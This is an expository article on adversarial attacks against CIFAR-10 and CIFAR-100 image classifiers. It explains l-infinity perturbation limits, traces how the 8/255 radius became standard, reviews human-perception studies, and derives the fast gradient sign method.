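# Sign-gradient and projected gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under an l-infinity limit

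## Background: image classifiers, gradients and the l-infinity limit

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. According to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with colleagues, independently found in 2013 that an attacker can compute such alterations by gradient optimisation. The best-known methods since then refine that idea. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Researchers usually limit how far each pixel value may move, and they compare attacks and defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,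 two collections of very small photographs.

### The images

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew them from the 80 million tiny images dataset. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the test set contains exactly 1,000 images of each class. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could count as either automobiles or trucks, are left out of both.

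Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The files store each number as one byte, an integer from 0 to 255. Most papers divide these integers by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which the smallest possible change to a stored image is 1/255.

CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same total numbers of training and test images as CIFAR-10, but it has 100 classes, with only 500 training and 100 test images each. It is considerably harder because each class has fewer examples and some classes are similar, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Standard models are classifiers trained only on unmodified images, and their clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images they classify correctly. The best standard models reach a clean accuracy of 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100, according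 to leaderboard figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

### From pixels to a loss, and back to pixels

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable weights, written θ, that turns the 3,072 numbers into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K, where K is 10 or 100, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities:

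p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. It is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it directly in logits:

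L = −log p_y = log(1 + sum over all i ≠ y of exp(z_i − z_y))

The loss therefore depends only on the gaps between logits. If the true class's logit on CIFAR-10 is 5 higher than each of the other nine, p_y is about 94% and the loss is about 0.06. If all ten logits are equal, p_y is 10% and the loss is log 10, or 2.30.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the image. This gives 3,072 derivatives, one per pixel value, and changing the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss makes the classifier worse on that image. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,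 backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently, just as it computes the gradients for training.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why tiny changes can flip a label. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction that increases the output raises it by ε·m·n. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR image with ε = 8/255, ε·n is about 96, so the output shifts by about 96 times the average weight size while no pixel value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual designs are close enough to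 linear to be vulnerable for the same reason.

### The allowed region

Without some limit the attacker could just paste in a picture of a different object. The usual limit on CIFAR uses the l-infinity norm, which for a list of changes δ is simply the largest of them in absolute value:

‖δ‖∞ = max over i of |δ_i|

Requiring ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the radius. It does not restrict how many values change, and attackers normally change nearly all of them. Geometrically, the permitted images fill a box of half-width ε around the original in 3,072 dimensions. The box also has to stay within valid pixel values, so the exact condition on each value of the altered image x′ is

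max(0, x_i − ε) ≤ x′_i ≤ min(1, x_i + ε)

With ε = 8/255, a value of 3/255 can rise to 11/255 but can fall only to 0. Each value has its own interval, independent of the other 3,071, so if an attack step overshoots, clipping each value separately brings the image back within the limits.

The main alternative, the l2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because an l2 limit applies to all the pixel values together, an attacker can change a few values by a lot if the rest change little. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can change every value by up to ε.

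Neither norm is a good model of what a real attacker would do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such norm limits highly limited but still defend their use. The limits rest on the premise that a small enough change leaves an image's true class the same, so any other label is an error. Under that premise, robustness can be defined exactly. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although it may still fail against other attacks even if it holds up under the limit.

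### The attack as a maximisation

What the attacker wants is an image in the box that the classifier gets wrong. One could write this as maximising an error function equal to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. But that function is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes, so its gradient is zero or undefined and gives no direction to move in. The standard fix is to maximise a smooth loss instead:

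maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]^3072

These attacks usually maximize the cross-entropy loss. It rises as the predicted probability of the true class falls, so increasing it tends to produce a wrong label.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, constructed a case where the image with the highest loss is not an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker can reach two images. On the first, the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over all ten classes but gives the true class slightly more than the others, so the label is still right even though the loss is about 2.30. On the second, it splits the probability between the true class and one wrong class and gives the wrong class slightly more, so the label is wrong even though the loss is only about 0.69. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy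 picks the first image and misses the adversarial example.

The case is artificial and doesn't show how often real attacks fail this way. Robey and colleagues let the number of classes, K, grow without limit, so the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For a fixed K, it is bounded. If the loss is above log K, the true class has less than 1/K of the probability, so another class must lead. If the loss is below log 2, the true class has more than half the probability, so it must lead. Between these values, the loss doesn't determine the predicted label. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.69 to 4.61 on CIFAR-100. Both ranges are still wide, and the choice of loss matters in practice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found several evaluations in which even a perfect optimiser of the chosen loss could have failed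 to produce an error.

The maximisation above is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and tries to make the model predict it, for example by lowering the cross-entropy computed with t in place of y. Targeted success is harder, and it implies untargeted success. This is why, as Tramèr and colleagues observe, papers that propose attacks tend to report targeted results and papers that propose defences tend to report untargeted ones, since in each case a good result on that test is stronger evidence for the proposed method.

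All of this assumes white-box access, in which the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients. Few real attackers have this access. The justification comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system, which Carlini and colleagues adopt for classifiers. A model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but a model that holds up against outsiders may do so only because they lack information.

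### Standard and robust models

Standard training picks the weights that minimise the average loss over unmodified images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes and E_(x,y) is the average over images and their true labels. The inner maximisation is the attack from the previous section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Adversarial training alternates between the two: for each batch of images, the training program runs an attack against the current weights, then updates the weights using the perturbed images with their original labels. The attack has to start afresh for every batch because a perturbation that caused a misclassification under earlier weights may not do so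 after an update.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so the program trains on the perturbations its attack finds. For the outer step, Mądry and colleagues relied on a theorem that justifies taking the gradient at the worst perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. They had neither, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

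Adversarial training on CIFAR produces models that are robust only relative to standard ones, and it also lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' widened ResNet, a common type of image network, reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of published robust models with that of standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points worse on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points worse on CIFAR-100. Many of the pairs had only similar architectures; with exact matches only, the gaps were 7.9 and 14.0 points. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at 8/255.

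The robustness of an adversarially trained network comes from training on perturbed images. Melis and colleagues trained a second network to copy the outputs of an adversarially trained one, using only unmodified CIFAR-10 images. The copy was slightly more accurate than the original on clean images (81.32% against 78.95%), but under AutoAttack at 8/255 its accuracy fell to 0.52%, while the original kept 42.48%.

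### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by running the classifier on it. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, found no adversarial example, and one may still exist elsewhere in the box. A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier makes no errors anywhere in the box. An attack can miss errors, but any error it finds is real, so **measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value**.

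Mądry and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways at 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. On a test set of 10,000 images, the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD is about 1,030 images that looked safe only because FGSM is the weaker attack. The network's true accuracy at this limit is therefore at most 45.8%, and these experiments cannot show how much lower it is.

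The overestimate can be far larger than that. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already been tested against attacks tailored to them. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

A lower bound on the true robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no image in the box changes the label. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and programs that attempt these proofs either approximate or run for a very long time. The lower and upper bounds can be close for networks trained to make such proofs easier. Melis and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.46%, and a verifier proved 35.60% of the images safe, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage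 point. This training reduced its clean accuracy to 53.49%.

Ordinary adversarially trained models are harder to verify. The teacher network in that work had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Running out of time does not show that an image is unsafe, but AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, so the teacher's true robust accuracy could be 41.99% or much lower.

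## How the radius is chosen, and why 8/255 became usual

Most published robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 refer to a radius of 8/255. The papers that established this number did not derive it from any measurement. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017 without giving a reason, and others kept it so that their results would be comparable. The usual arguments for it, that people can hardly see such a change and that it does not change the true label, are each only partly right.

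### Where the number came from

Early work aimed for changes that people could not see, but it did not set a specific radius. Goodfellow and colleagues cited a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that the human eye could not tell some adversarial examples from the original images in ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, then tried sizes from 2 to 128 levels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, where a level is one step on the 0 to 255 scale. At the large end, the single-step attack added so much noise that even people could not recognise the picture. They kept the rest of their experiments at 16 levels or below because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all, and the attacks still caused plenty of errors. That is a real justification, although it relies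 on their own visual judgement. An earlier ImageNet paper, *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), had put the point where sign perturbations become visible at about 15 levels, also by looking at examples.

In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported accuracy at radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and didn't explain the choice. They also drew a random radius between 0 and 16 for each training image, because they had found that a network trained at one fixed radius became robust only at that radius.

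So 8 was one value among several when Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked their CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8 levels, and they gave no reason for choosing it over 4 or 16. They did explain that they chose the l-infinity box because they wanted a set of changes that captures perceptual similarity and others had already studied it. They left richer notions of similarity to future research. The field did not settle on 8 at once. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which appeared two months later, trained on CIFAR-10 with radii of up to 16, drawn at random as Kurakin and colleagues had done.

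A public challenge probably made 8/255 the usual radius. Mądry and colleagues released their code and their trained networks, and invited everyone to attack them. The settings of the *cifar10 challenge* code include an epsilon, "the maximum allowed perturbation per pixel", and anyone who wanted to show a stronger attack on that network had to respect the same limit. For CIFAR-10, *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) used the public model and counted an attack as successful only within that model's training radius, 8/255. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the paper trained its own model and used a radius of 0.1, because a larger one would have reduced accuracy too much.

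Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote in *RobustBench* that testing new attacks on the public Mądry model had become common practice, and they worried that some attacks had begun to overfit to it. Their leaderboard, which Bunzel calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, fixed the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. They said that the literature had established these thresholds and had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same, but the paper that introduced 8/255 for CIFAR-10 gave no argument for it.

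Since then, papers have mostly used 8/255 because earlier papers did. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses it on CIFAR-10, "similar to all previous works". Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found 27, each with more than 100 citations, that limited attacks by a pixel norm. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had. A fifth of them assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

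### One radius in several units

Mądry and colleagues used different units for the two radii in their paper. They gave ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, in pixel levels from 0 to 255, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 1 scale, the CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255, or 0.0314, and the MNIST radius is almost ten times as large.

Many papers round 8/255 to a short decimal. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use 0.031, which is 7.9 levels, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses 0.032, which is 8.2 levels. The difference from 8/255 is 1 or 2% of the radius, which hardly matters for an attack that works with decimal numbers. It matters more if the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file, which holds only whole levels, because 0.031 then allows a change of 7 levels and 0.032 allows 8.

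Normalisation causes much bigger errors. Before an image enters the network, most programs subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. For the red channel of CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 0.247, so a change of 0.0314 in the image becomes 0.0314 / 0.247 = 0.127 after normalisation. An attack program that works on normalised values therefore needs a limit of about 0.127 for that channel. A limit of 8/255 would shrink the true radius to 0.0314 × 0.247 = 0.0077, which is about 2 levels.

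A mistake like this can make a model look far more robust than it is. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran AutoAttack on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at several radii. The network kept 45.5% accuracy at 8/255 and 76.0% at 2/255. An evaluator who applied the 8/255 limit to normalised inputs instead of pixel values would report an accuracy close to 76.0%.

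Published work uses different pixel scales, so the same ε can mean different limits. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) lists an attack with ε = 0.03 and a CIFAR-10 pixel range of −2 to 2. That range is four times as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so 0.03 corresponds to about 0.0075 on the usual scale, or just under 2 levels. Two small networks in that paper kept 27% and 10% accuracy under PGD, and a reader who takes 0.03 to mean roughly 8/255 will overestimate the robustness of both. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) found that software tools normalise ImageNet pictures differently for the same model, and that a single tool may use different formulas for different models. One formula maps the levels to the range −0.5 to 0.5, where 8 levels are 0.031, and another maps them to −1 to 1, where 8 levels are 0.063.

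Mądry and colleagues standardised each image separately, so a fixed limit in standardised units would allow a different number of levels for each image. Making normalisation the first layer of the model avoids this problem, because the attack then works on images with values from 0 to 1, and a limit of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 levels.

### Can people see it?

The best direct evidence on visibility comes from larger pictures than CIFAR's. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, 224 pixels wide, both in their original form and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants judged whether each picture had been perturbed. They did badly at the small radii, were right more often than not at 4/255, and spotted more than 80% of the perturbed pictures at 8/255.

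The participants had seen a perturbed example beforehand, so they knew what to look for, and four of every five pictures in the test were perturbed. Someone glancing at a photograph without suspicion would surely notice less. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with calling 8/255 imperceptible, and Redgrave and Czajka concluded that attacks of this size may be too noticeable to count as real successes.

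An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), reports a milder result. In it, 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and attacked images and graded the difference: 1 for none, 2 for perceptible but not annoying, and 3 for annoying. The average grade stayed below 2 for changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, so 8 levels is mild by this standard. The average rose above 2.5 for 16 and 32 levels, so 16 levels is not mild, although Kurakin and colleagues accepted it as slight noise.

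Neither result carries over directly to CIFAR. A 32-by-32 image is either tiny on the screen or enlarged until it is blocky, and both affect how visible noise is. Visibility also depends on the kind of picture. *SORA* cuts the radius to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, to keep the changes invisible to people and avoid distorting the image enough to alter its label.

### Does the true label survive?

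For a robustness test, keeping the image's true label matters more than keeping the perturbation invisible. If an attack changes an image of a horse so much that people would call it a dog, the test counts the correct answer "dog" as an error.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this on CIFAR-10 itself. They had trained a very robust model, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after the attack. Three people classified the attacked versions of these images and then the clean versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 classified the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

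The people's average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, roughly 25% lower than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the model had withstood. This puts average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, and GPT-4's at 85.31%.

They called an image valid if at least two of the four participants named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. In the rest, participants mostly could not make out a clear object.

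This is the most relevant evidence on whether 8/255 preserves labels, but it is limited. All three people belonged to the research team. The 2,629 images include about 630 that the model misclassified before any attack, which are likely to be harder than average for people too. However, the attack targeted the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

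The figure also comes from attacks on a very robust model. An attack follows its target's gradients, and to change a robust model's prediction it has to alter features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work, on larger images and with other perturbation limits, in which images made against robust networks fooled people more easily than images made against standard ones. Perturbations from standard networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. The same radius can therefore leave nearly every label valid in attacks on a standard model but invalidate a noticeable share in attacks on a robust one, and the problem grows as models become more robust.

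At 16/255, researchers do not assume that a perturbed image keeps its correct label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan, 2022) presents a training method for such large radii on CIFAR-10. It assumes that some perturbations within the larger limit would change a human's answer and others would not. The method tries to match the network's predictions to the human answer, whereas plain adversarial training uses the original label in both cases. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training already create some invalid images at the usual radius.

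The radius also has a hard upper limit. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, which no classifier can label. They were objecting to a published claim of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

### How far apart the classes are

One could try to choose the radius without human judges by measuring the l-infinity distance between images of different classes. If a cat image and a dog image in the dataset were within 2ε of each other, the boxes of radius ε around them would overlap, and no classifier could label every point in both boxes correctly.

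Yang and colleagues used an exact nearest-neighbour search to measure the distance between classes on CIFAR-10. The smallest l-infinity distance is 0.212 between two training images of different classes, and 0.220 between a test image and a training image of another class. Boxes of radius 8/255 overlap only if their centres are less than 0.063 apart, so the boxes around these images do not overlap across classes. The radius could reach 0.106, or 27 levels, before boxes around training images of different classes met, which is more than three times the usual radius.

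From this they proved that a classifier could in principle be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on such data. Suppose every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class of the nearest image. If an image moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its original position and more than r from every image in another class, because it started at least 2r away from them. The classifier therefore still labels it correctly. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses the same figure of 0.106 and shows that a simple two-layer network of a special type can represent such a classifier.

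This proof has limited bearing on real classifiers because it assumes a classifier built with the labels of every image, including the test images. A real classifier is built from the training images alone, and a test image can be far from the training images of every other class and even farther from those of its own. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) objects that separation guarantees a clear margin around each image but doesn't guarantee that the nearest neighbour has the right label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the dataset, not all possible photographs.

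Similar photographs can also be far apart in l-infinity distance. A distance of 0.212 means that at least one of the 3,072 values differs by 54 levels, and two photographs of the same dog taken a moment apart would often differ that much somewhere along an edge. This explains how the classes can be so far apart while Bartoldson and colleagues still found attacked images of horses, within 8/255 of the originals, that people no longer call horses. The measurement doesn't include those images because they are not in the dataset. Class separation alone would allow a radius of 27 levels, far beyond the 16 at which researchers already expect some labels to change. It rules out very large radii but gives little reason to choose 8/255.

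The distance between classes is also a poor guide to choosing a radius for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), which concerns corrupted images rather than attacked ones, found the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a training radius below a fifth of the value that this distance suggests.

### How accuracy falls as the radius grows

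A radius can also be a poor choice because it makes models hard to tell apart. If it is too small, nearly every model passes, and if it is too large, every model fails. Redgrave and Czajka measured accuracy under AutoAttack at four radii, training each model five times and averaging the results. The table shows results for their larger networks, which are widened ResNets. The adversarially trained ones learned from 10-step PGD attacks at 8/255.

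| Training and dataset | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 74.65% | 14.09% | 1.73% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 57.39% | 50.67% | 44.17% | 33.22% | 17.23% |

A radius of one level (1/255) cuts the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94% to 38%. At 4/255 accuracy is close to zero. At 8/255 every standard model scores zero, so that radius is useless for comparing standard models, and an attack that fails on one of them at 8/255 is weak.

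The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model loses accuracy almost steadily, by about 4 points for the first level and about 5 points per level between 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255 its accuracy is far from both zero and its clean value, which leaves room for differences between defences to show. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90% however much computing power went into training, which is close to their estimate for people. They estimated that reaching human performance by known methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is therefore a hard test on which models can still improve, although a perfect score is probably out of reach for any model.

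Mądry and colleagues plotted a similar curve in 2017 for their own CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained at 8/255 and attacked with PGD at many radii. Its accuracy at every smaller radius was at least as high as at 8/255. One would expect this, since a smaller box lies inside the larger one, but Kurakin and colleagues, who trained with one-step attacks, had reported that training at one fixed radius gave robustness only at that radius. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply soon after the training radius, so robust accuracy at one radius is a poor guide to accuracy at a larger one.

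Even the ranking of methods can change with the radius. Redgrave and Czajka proposed a form of adversarial training that leaves the most informative parts of each image unperturbed. With the larger CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was higher than that of ordinary adversarial training at 1/255 (81.3% to 80.1%) but lower at 8/255 (36.5% to 45.5%). A leaderboard that used only 8/255 would put ordinary adversarial training well ahead, though someone worried about changes that people can't see might prefer Redgrave and Czajka's method. This is a good reason to report accuracy at several radii, which requires only more computing time.

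### Other radii, and CIFAR-100

Redgrave and Czajka include 1/255 and 2/255 because people rarely notice such small changes, which they consider more dangerous than larger ones when a human operator is watching. These radii also seem useful for comparing attacks, because they are the only ones in the table at which a standard model keeps enough accuracy for one attack to do visibly better than another. Even so, at small radii a single-step attack often does nearly as well as one with many steps.

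Some papers, such as *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), treat 4/255 as the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Their accuracy figures can't be compared directly with figures at 8/255. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the table, accuracy differs by 21 points between the two radii. Work at 16/255, such as that of Addepalli and colleagues, involves changes that people may well see, and it has to account for changes in an image's true label.

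A radius under another norm sets a different test, even when papers print the two side by side. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives 0.5 as the common l2 radius for CIFAR-10, next to 8/255 for l-infinity. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit.

CIFAR-100 seems to have inherited 8/255 from CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues set the same radius for both datasets and gave one reason for all their thresholds. The images in both have the same size and format, so a given change should be about equally visible. However, some CIFAR-100 classes are harder to tell apart. Turning a picture of a frog into a picture of a truck takes a large change, but a smaller one could plausibly blur the difference between a maple and an oak. The two measurements that bear most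 directly on the radius, by Bartoldson and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, cover CIFAR-10 but not CIFAR-100. The 17% in the table may partly reflect pictures that people would also get wrong.

### The objection to the box itself

Some critics think that no radius would be right, because an l-infinity box has the wrong shape. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting a photograph changes many pixel values a great deal, though people still see the same photograph. It adds that people may see something else if a few important edges are removed, although this change is small by the usual norms. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) made this case with thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. As Sen and colleagues describe the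 study, people could put two altered versions of an image into different categories although both were equally far from the original.

Sen and colleagues tested the idea more directly, on three ImageNet photographs. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it, and 42 of the 68 passed the attention checks. If people judged similarity by the l-infinity norm, the threshold would be the same for every pattern of change. For a picture of a cat, the median threshold was 35 levels for a change covering 8 by 12 pixels and 12 levels for one covering 101 by 101. This mismatch could be specific to l-infinity, which ignores how many values change, so they also compared two patterns that each changed the red value of 288 pixels. People noticed the change at 62 levels when the pixels were scattered at random and at 37 when they surrounded the cat's eyes. Every l-p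 norm gives these two patterns the same size when the change per pixel is equal, so none of these norms can match what people see.

The 2015 foveation paper also suggests that the l-infinity threshold depends on how a perturbation is spread over the picture. Its threshold was 15 levels for sign perturbations, which spread evenly, and 100 for perturbations from a different optimiser, which change some values much more than others.

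Better measures are hard to find. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) replaced the norm with the structural similarity index, a measure of image quality. Their attacks broke adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and produced better-looking images than a rival attack. But Sen and colleagues had tested structural similarity, and it didn't match their participants' judgements either. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) used human judgements in the attack instead. Twenty participants picked the variants closest to the original from sets that included CIFAR-10 images. They largely agreed with each other but disagreed with the ranking by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This method works for an experiment, but it isn't practical to repeat on 10,000 images for every new model.

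Real attackers don't have to stay within the l-infinity limit either, which is why Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) invited attacks with arbitrary images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that small rotations still fool models made robust to l-infinity changes, and that physical attacks such as stickers and fake eyeglasses are hard to define mathematically.

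Defenders of the l-infinity limit concede most of this. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient, and note that researchers are working on limits closer to human perception. But the l-infinity limit is precise. Anyone can check whether an attack stayed within it by subtracting the original image from the altered one, and two laboratories that use the same radius are running the same test. In its announcement, Google names another advantage, which is that researchers can assume the original label still applies.

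Bartoldson and colleagues undermined that last assumption, and robustness is "necessary" only where it holds. They proposed keeping the l-infinity limit and removing the 727 invalid images from the test set, which raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But those images became invalid in an attack on one particular model. An attack on another model would spoil a different set, so an exact correction would need people to check the images again for each attack.

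## The single sign-gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, gives the attacker a way to raise the loss within the box set by the evaluator's chosen radius. It replaces the loss with a linear function that matches it near the original image and whose maximum over the box is easy to write down.

### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry g_i for each pixel value. The formulas here omit the weights and the true label, which stay fixed. For small changes δ,

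L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + … + g_3072·δ_3072

The attacker can't influence L(x), so only the sum matters. Each δ_i appears in just one term and has its own limits, −ε and ε, which means the attacker can solve 3,072 tiny problems separately. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε·|g_i|, and the whole attack is

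x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε·(|g_1| + … + |g_3072|), which is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove more generally that the best attack under an l_p limit raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the l_q norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under an l2 limit, the increase is ε times the gradient's l2 norm, and the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself.

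The l-infinity limit applies to each pixel value separately, so moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Every value with a nonzero derivative should therefore move by the full ε, and the size of g_i doesn't affect the step. Suppose two pixel values have derivatives of 1 and 0.1. The sign step moves both by ε and gains 1.1ε. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the gradient's proportions and scales it so that its largest entry moves by ε. Here that would move the second value by only 0.1ε and gain 1.01ε. The shortfall is larger when there are thousands of small derivatives and only a few large ones.

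Since every value moves to one end of its interval, the result is a corner of the box. The box has 2^3072 corners, and the signs of the gradient determine which one to use, so no search is needed. The exception is a derivative of exactly zero, for which *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) sets sign(0) to 0, leaving that pixel value unchanged. The solution still holds after clipping to the range from 0 to 1, because a clipped value is still at the end of its permitted interval.

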